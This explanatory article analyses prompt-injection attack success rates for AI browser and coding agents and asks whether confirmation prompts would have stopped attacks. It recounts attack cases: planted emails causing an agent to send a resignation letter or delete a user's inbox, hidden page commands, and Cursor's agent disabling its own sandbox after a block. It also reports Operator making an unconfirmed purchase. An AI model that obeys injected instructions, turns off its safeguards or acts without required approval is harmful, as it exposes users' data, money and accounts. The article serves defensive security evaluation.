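Testers measure an agent's resistance to attacks by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In August 2025, Anthropic published a rate of 23.6% for its browser agent before new safeguards were added. A year later, it published rates at or near zero for the product with safeguards. No user took part in these tests, so the results measure the model and its filters, but not how many attacks a user would have stopped by answering an approval prompt.

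### Tests without a user

Anthropic ran all its 2025 safety evaluations in autonomous mode, according to a note in its *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. By default, the pilot version asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users who kept this default therefore had protection that the 23.6% figure does not reflect. Willison also attributes the figure to autonomous mode.

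By a rough calculation, that layer could have cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the new safeguards from 11.2% to between 2.7% and 9.7%. The lower figure applies if users refused 76% of requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, and the higher if they refused 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Both figures assume that a misled agent would still have asked the user before the last step of each attack. If it asked only half the time, about 7% of attacks would succeed even with the more careful users.

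Leaving the user out of a test can also make the safeguards look more effective than they are. When one of Anthropic's probes flags a page as suspicious, Claude receives a warning and may then check with the user before acting. An attack that ends with such a question presumably counts as a failure in the test, but in real use it succeeds if the user says yes. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks ended with a question to the user.

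### Three tests that don't form a trend

The August 2025 test had 123 cases in 29 scenarios. In November 2025, Anthropic switched to an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. By August 2026, Anthropic had retired the original test because none of its attacks succeeded against the company's newest models, even without probes or automatic review. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

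| Test | Agent | Before added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, with probes and automatic review | 3.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 appears in two tests with what should be roughly the same safeguards, and its attack success rate is 12 times as high in the later one. Most of that difference probably comes from the change in attacks, although Anthropic also changed how it ran the model and graded the results. Newer models beat the old test completely, so the rise from the pilot's 11.2% to the later 16.7% does not mean that the product became easier to attack.

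Comparing two rows from the same test is safer. For Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards of November 2025 stopped about five in six of the attacks that worked on the bare model. Against the 2026 attacks, the safeguards from November 2025 stopped only about one in 20. The most likely explanation is that the filters recognised known techniques and the professionals used others. The 2026 filters could fail in the same way when attackers change their methods again.

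With probes and automatic review in place, no attack in the 2026 test succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

### How much the filters add

Anthropic gives more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical document that accompanied the model's release. Its browser test has 129 environments with ten attack attempts in each, and runs the agent in Claude Cowork. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

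| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attempts from about 406 to one. This is good evidence that filters can stop attacks that would fool the model, though it doesn't show how much the probes and the automatic reviewer each contributed. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the red-teamers could practice against auto mode, as a determined attacker would.

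The filters matter because a newer model isn't always harder to attack. VentureBeat's coverage of the May 2026 results described the rate without safeguards as dropping with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 5.9%, but the later Mythos 5 scored 29.7% in what appears to be the same test.

Neither setting in the test matches Manual mode, which keeps the probes but replaces the automatic reviewer with a person. Users deciding whether to leave Auto would need a comparison with Manual mode. The test also provides little evidence about Skip, because Claude Cowork keeps its probes on even when auto mode is off.

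OpenAI has published less that can be compared with these figures. According to VentureBeat, its GPT-5.5 system card covers prompt injection only through connectors, which link the model to other services, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew about.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and published the results in its August announcement about Claude Code. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

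| Agent | With automatic reviewer | Without reviewer or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For Claude, the test barely measures auto mode, though Anthropic presents the result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models had already resisted nearly every attack, so the filters had at most two left to stop. The Codex results show a reviewer's effect much more clearly, with successes falling from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts.

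The comparison between companies has several weaknesses. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so Anthropic stresses that every tested model faced unseen attacks. But Anthropic may have trained its later models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, which would favour Anthropic. The later Claude models may also share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, which would favour OpenAI. We can't tell which effect is larger. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

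Trajectory Labs connected both coding tools to Chrome with its own software. It didn't test either company's browser extension or any safeguards the extensions include. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of a complete product.

The true success rate could also be above zero even though no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, a true rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes 5% of the time, so 0.4% is the usual upper bound at 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are close to repeats of the same trial. If every run of a scenario gives the same result, the test has only 72 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

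The system card suggests that the larger bound is more realistic. Opus 5's 3.70% corresponds to about 48 successful attempts. If these had fallen at random across the 129 environments, about 40 environments would have had at least one. Only 11 did, so whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the scenario. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, and don't limit what an attacker could achieve with a new method.

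### Attackers who keep trying

On 27 August 2026, 20 days after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. The claim concerns coding, and one researcher's success rate with one attack is not comparable with a rate across many scenarios. It does show that a zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a new attack will fail.

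Public competitions come closer to this kind of persistence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in tool use, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The work is only partly independent because staff from Anthropic and Meta took part, alongside government researchers from the United States and Britain.

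Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

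An attacker who plants a review on a travel site gets another attempt each time an agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the attack would succeed about twice if 1,000 agents read the review. A confirmation prompt might be the only protection left for those two users, who would have had no earlier warning.

Competitors may soon test more complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

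Independent researchers have also tested shipped browsers, mostly to find out whether an attack is possible rather than how often it works. One example is Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, in which Darinor counts four of seven browsers as vulnerable.

### When the agent does something else entirely

Individual cases can't establish a success rate, but they show more about prompts than the tests do, because each involves a user's request and a final action that someone could have refused.

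In February 2025, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to several grocery services, not thinking about the credit cards he had saved there, and later walked away from his computer. After a few minutes, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Although nobody had attacked the agent, it had bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19, or $31.43 with fees and a tip, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

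Operator should have asked before buying anything. In Fowler's article, republished by the NZ Herald, OpenAI admits that Operator made a mistake and fell short of its safeguards. A confirmation prompt would almost certainly have stopped the purchase, because Fowler had asked only for a price. It would also have worked while he was away and couldn't watch the agent, since the agent would have waited for his answer.

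The incident also shows why the contents of a prompt should come from the shop's page or the payment system. Operator told Fowler the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If he had wanted the eggs, he could have approved the purchase based on the wrong price.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained to attack Atlas's agent. The model could try each attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning about it, and revise the attack before using it. In one demonstration, it placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead wrote and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

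OpenAI designed its agents to ask before sending an email, but its account of the demonstration doesn't mention a confirmation. If the agent had shown the recipient and the text, few people would have approved a resignation in place of an out-of-office reply. A prompt that read only "Send this email?" would have been a much weaker safeguard, because this user expected the agent to work with email.

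OpenAI used attacks of this kind to train a more resistant agent, which it released to all Atlas users. It also advised users to give specific instructions and avoid requests such as reviewing all their email and taking whatever action is needed. The advice is reasonable, but this attack worked even though the user had made a specific request, to draft an out-of-office reply.

Watching the agent would have been a poor substitute for a prompt here, because the user would have had to notice the letter before the agent sent it. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

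Perplexity's Comet had a similar weakness in a more ordinary situation. Brave, a rival browser maker, found that Comet might follow commands hidden in a web page when the user asked for a summary of the page. Nolan reports that this could expose private data such as the user's emails. A confirmation prompt would have had a good chance of stopping the attack, because a request to open a mailbox would look strange to someone who had asked for a summary. But the browser would have to ask before the agent reads private data, and most confirmation rules concern paying, sending or deleting.

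### When the attack looks like the task

A confirmation prompt helps less if the attacker's action resembles what the user wanted. Anthropic found an example while testing the 2025 pilot. Claude was processing a user's inbox when it read an email that appeared to come from her employer and said that emails needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude then selected and deleted her emails without asking.

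The planted email also claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, so the attacker was trying to influence whether the agent asked before deleting as well as whether it deleted. The claim would not have affected a check in ordinary software. Anthropic's later safeguards stopped this attack, and Claude identified the message as probable phishing.

Whether a confirmation prompt would have prevented the deletion depends on what the user asked Claude to do, and Anthropic doesn't give her exact words. If she had asked for draft replies, a question about deleting her mail would have stood out. If she had asked Claude to tidy the inbox, deletion would have been part of the job, and she could easily have approved it. To catch the mistake, she would have needed to see how many messages Claude was about to delete and which ones.

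TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a flaw in Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail but isn't a browser. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with a disguised instruction, and Manus ran the code in the email before notifying the owner of anything suspicious. The security mechanism that sent the warning had interrupted cruder attacks in time, so the owner could refuse only if the software recognised the danger first. The company has fixed the flaw.

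Attacks have also succeeded when a permission prompt appeared at the right moment. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, October 2026) describes Forever Security's tests of the small browsers inside five coding assistants. In Cursor, a web page offered the developer a harmless-looking setup button and hid a command for the agent. The agent asked for permission to run it, and the developer could approve by pressing Enter once. Someone who had just seen a setup page would expect a request to run something, though a careful reader might have refused.

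Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, without any instruction on the page to do so. A sandbox that the agent can turn off offers little protection after a mistaken approval. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

Forever also found that in Claude Desktop, Codex and VS Code, a malicious file in a project could read other files on the developer's computer after the developer asked the assistant to set up the project and clicked a link it offered. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, pointing out that developers must first confirm that they trust the project folder. Anthropic accepted a report that another company filed a day later. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, told Help Net Security that the assistants are unusable without that trust, "so everyone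 just hits 'Trust'".

The developer gives that approval before there is any particular action to judge, much like choosing "always allow" for a website. After the link was clicked, the file collected passwords and keys and sent them out without any visible sign. Forever demonstrated this on its own machine, but a developer in the same position would have had no final prompt to refuse.
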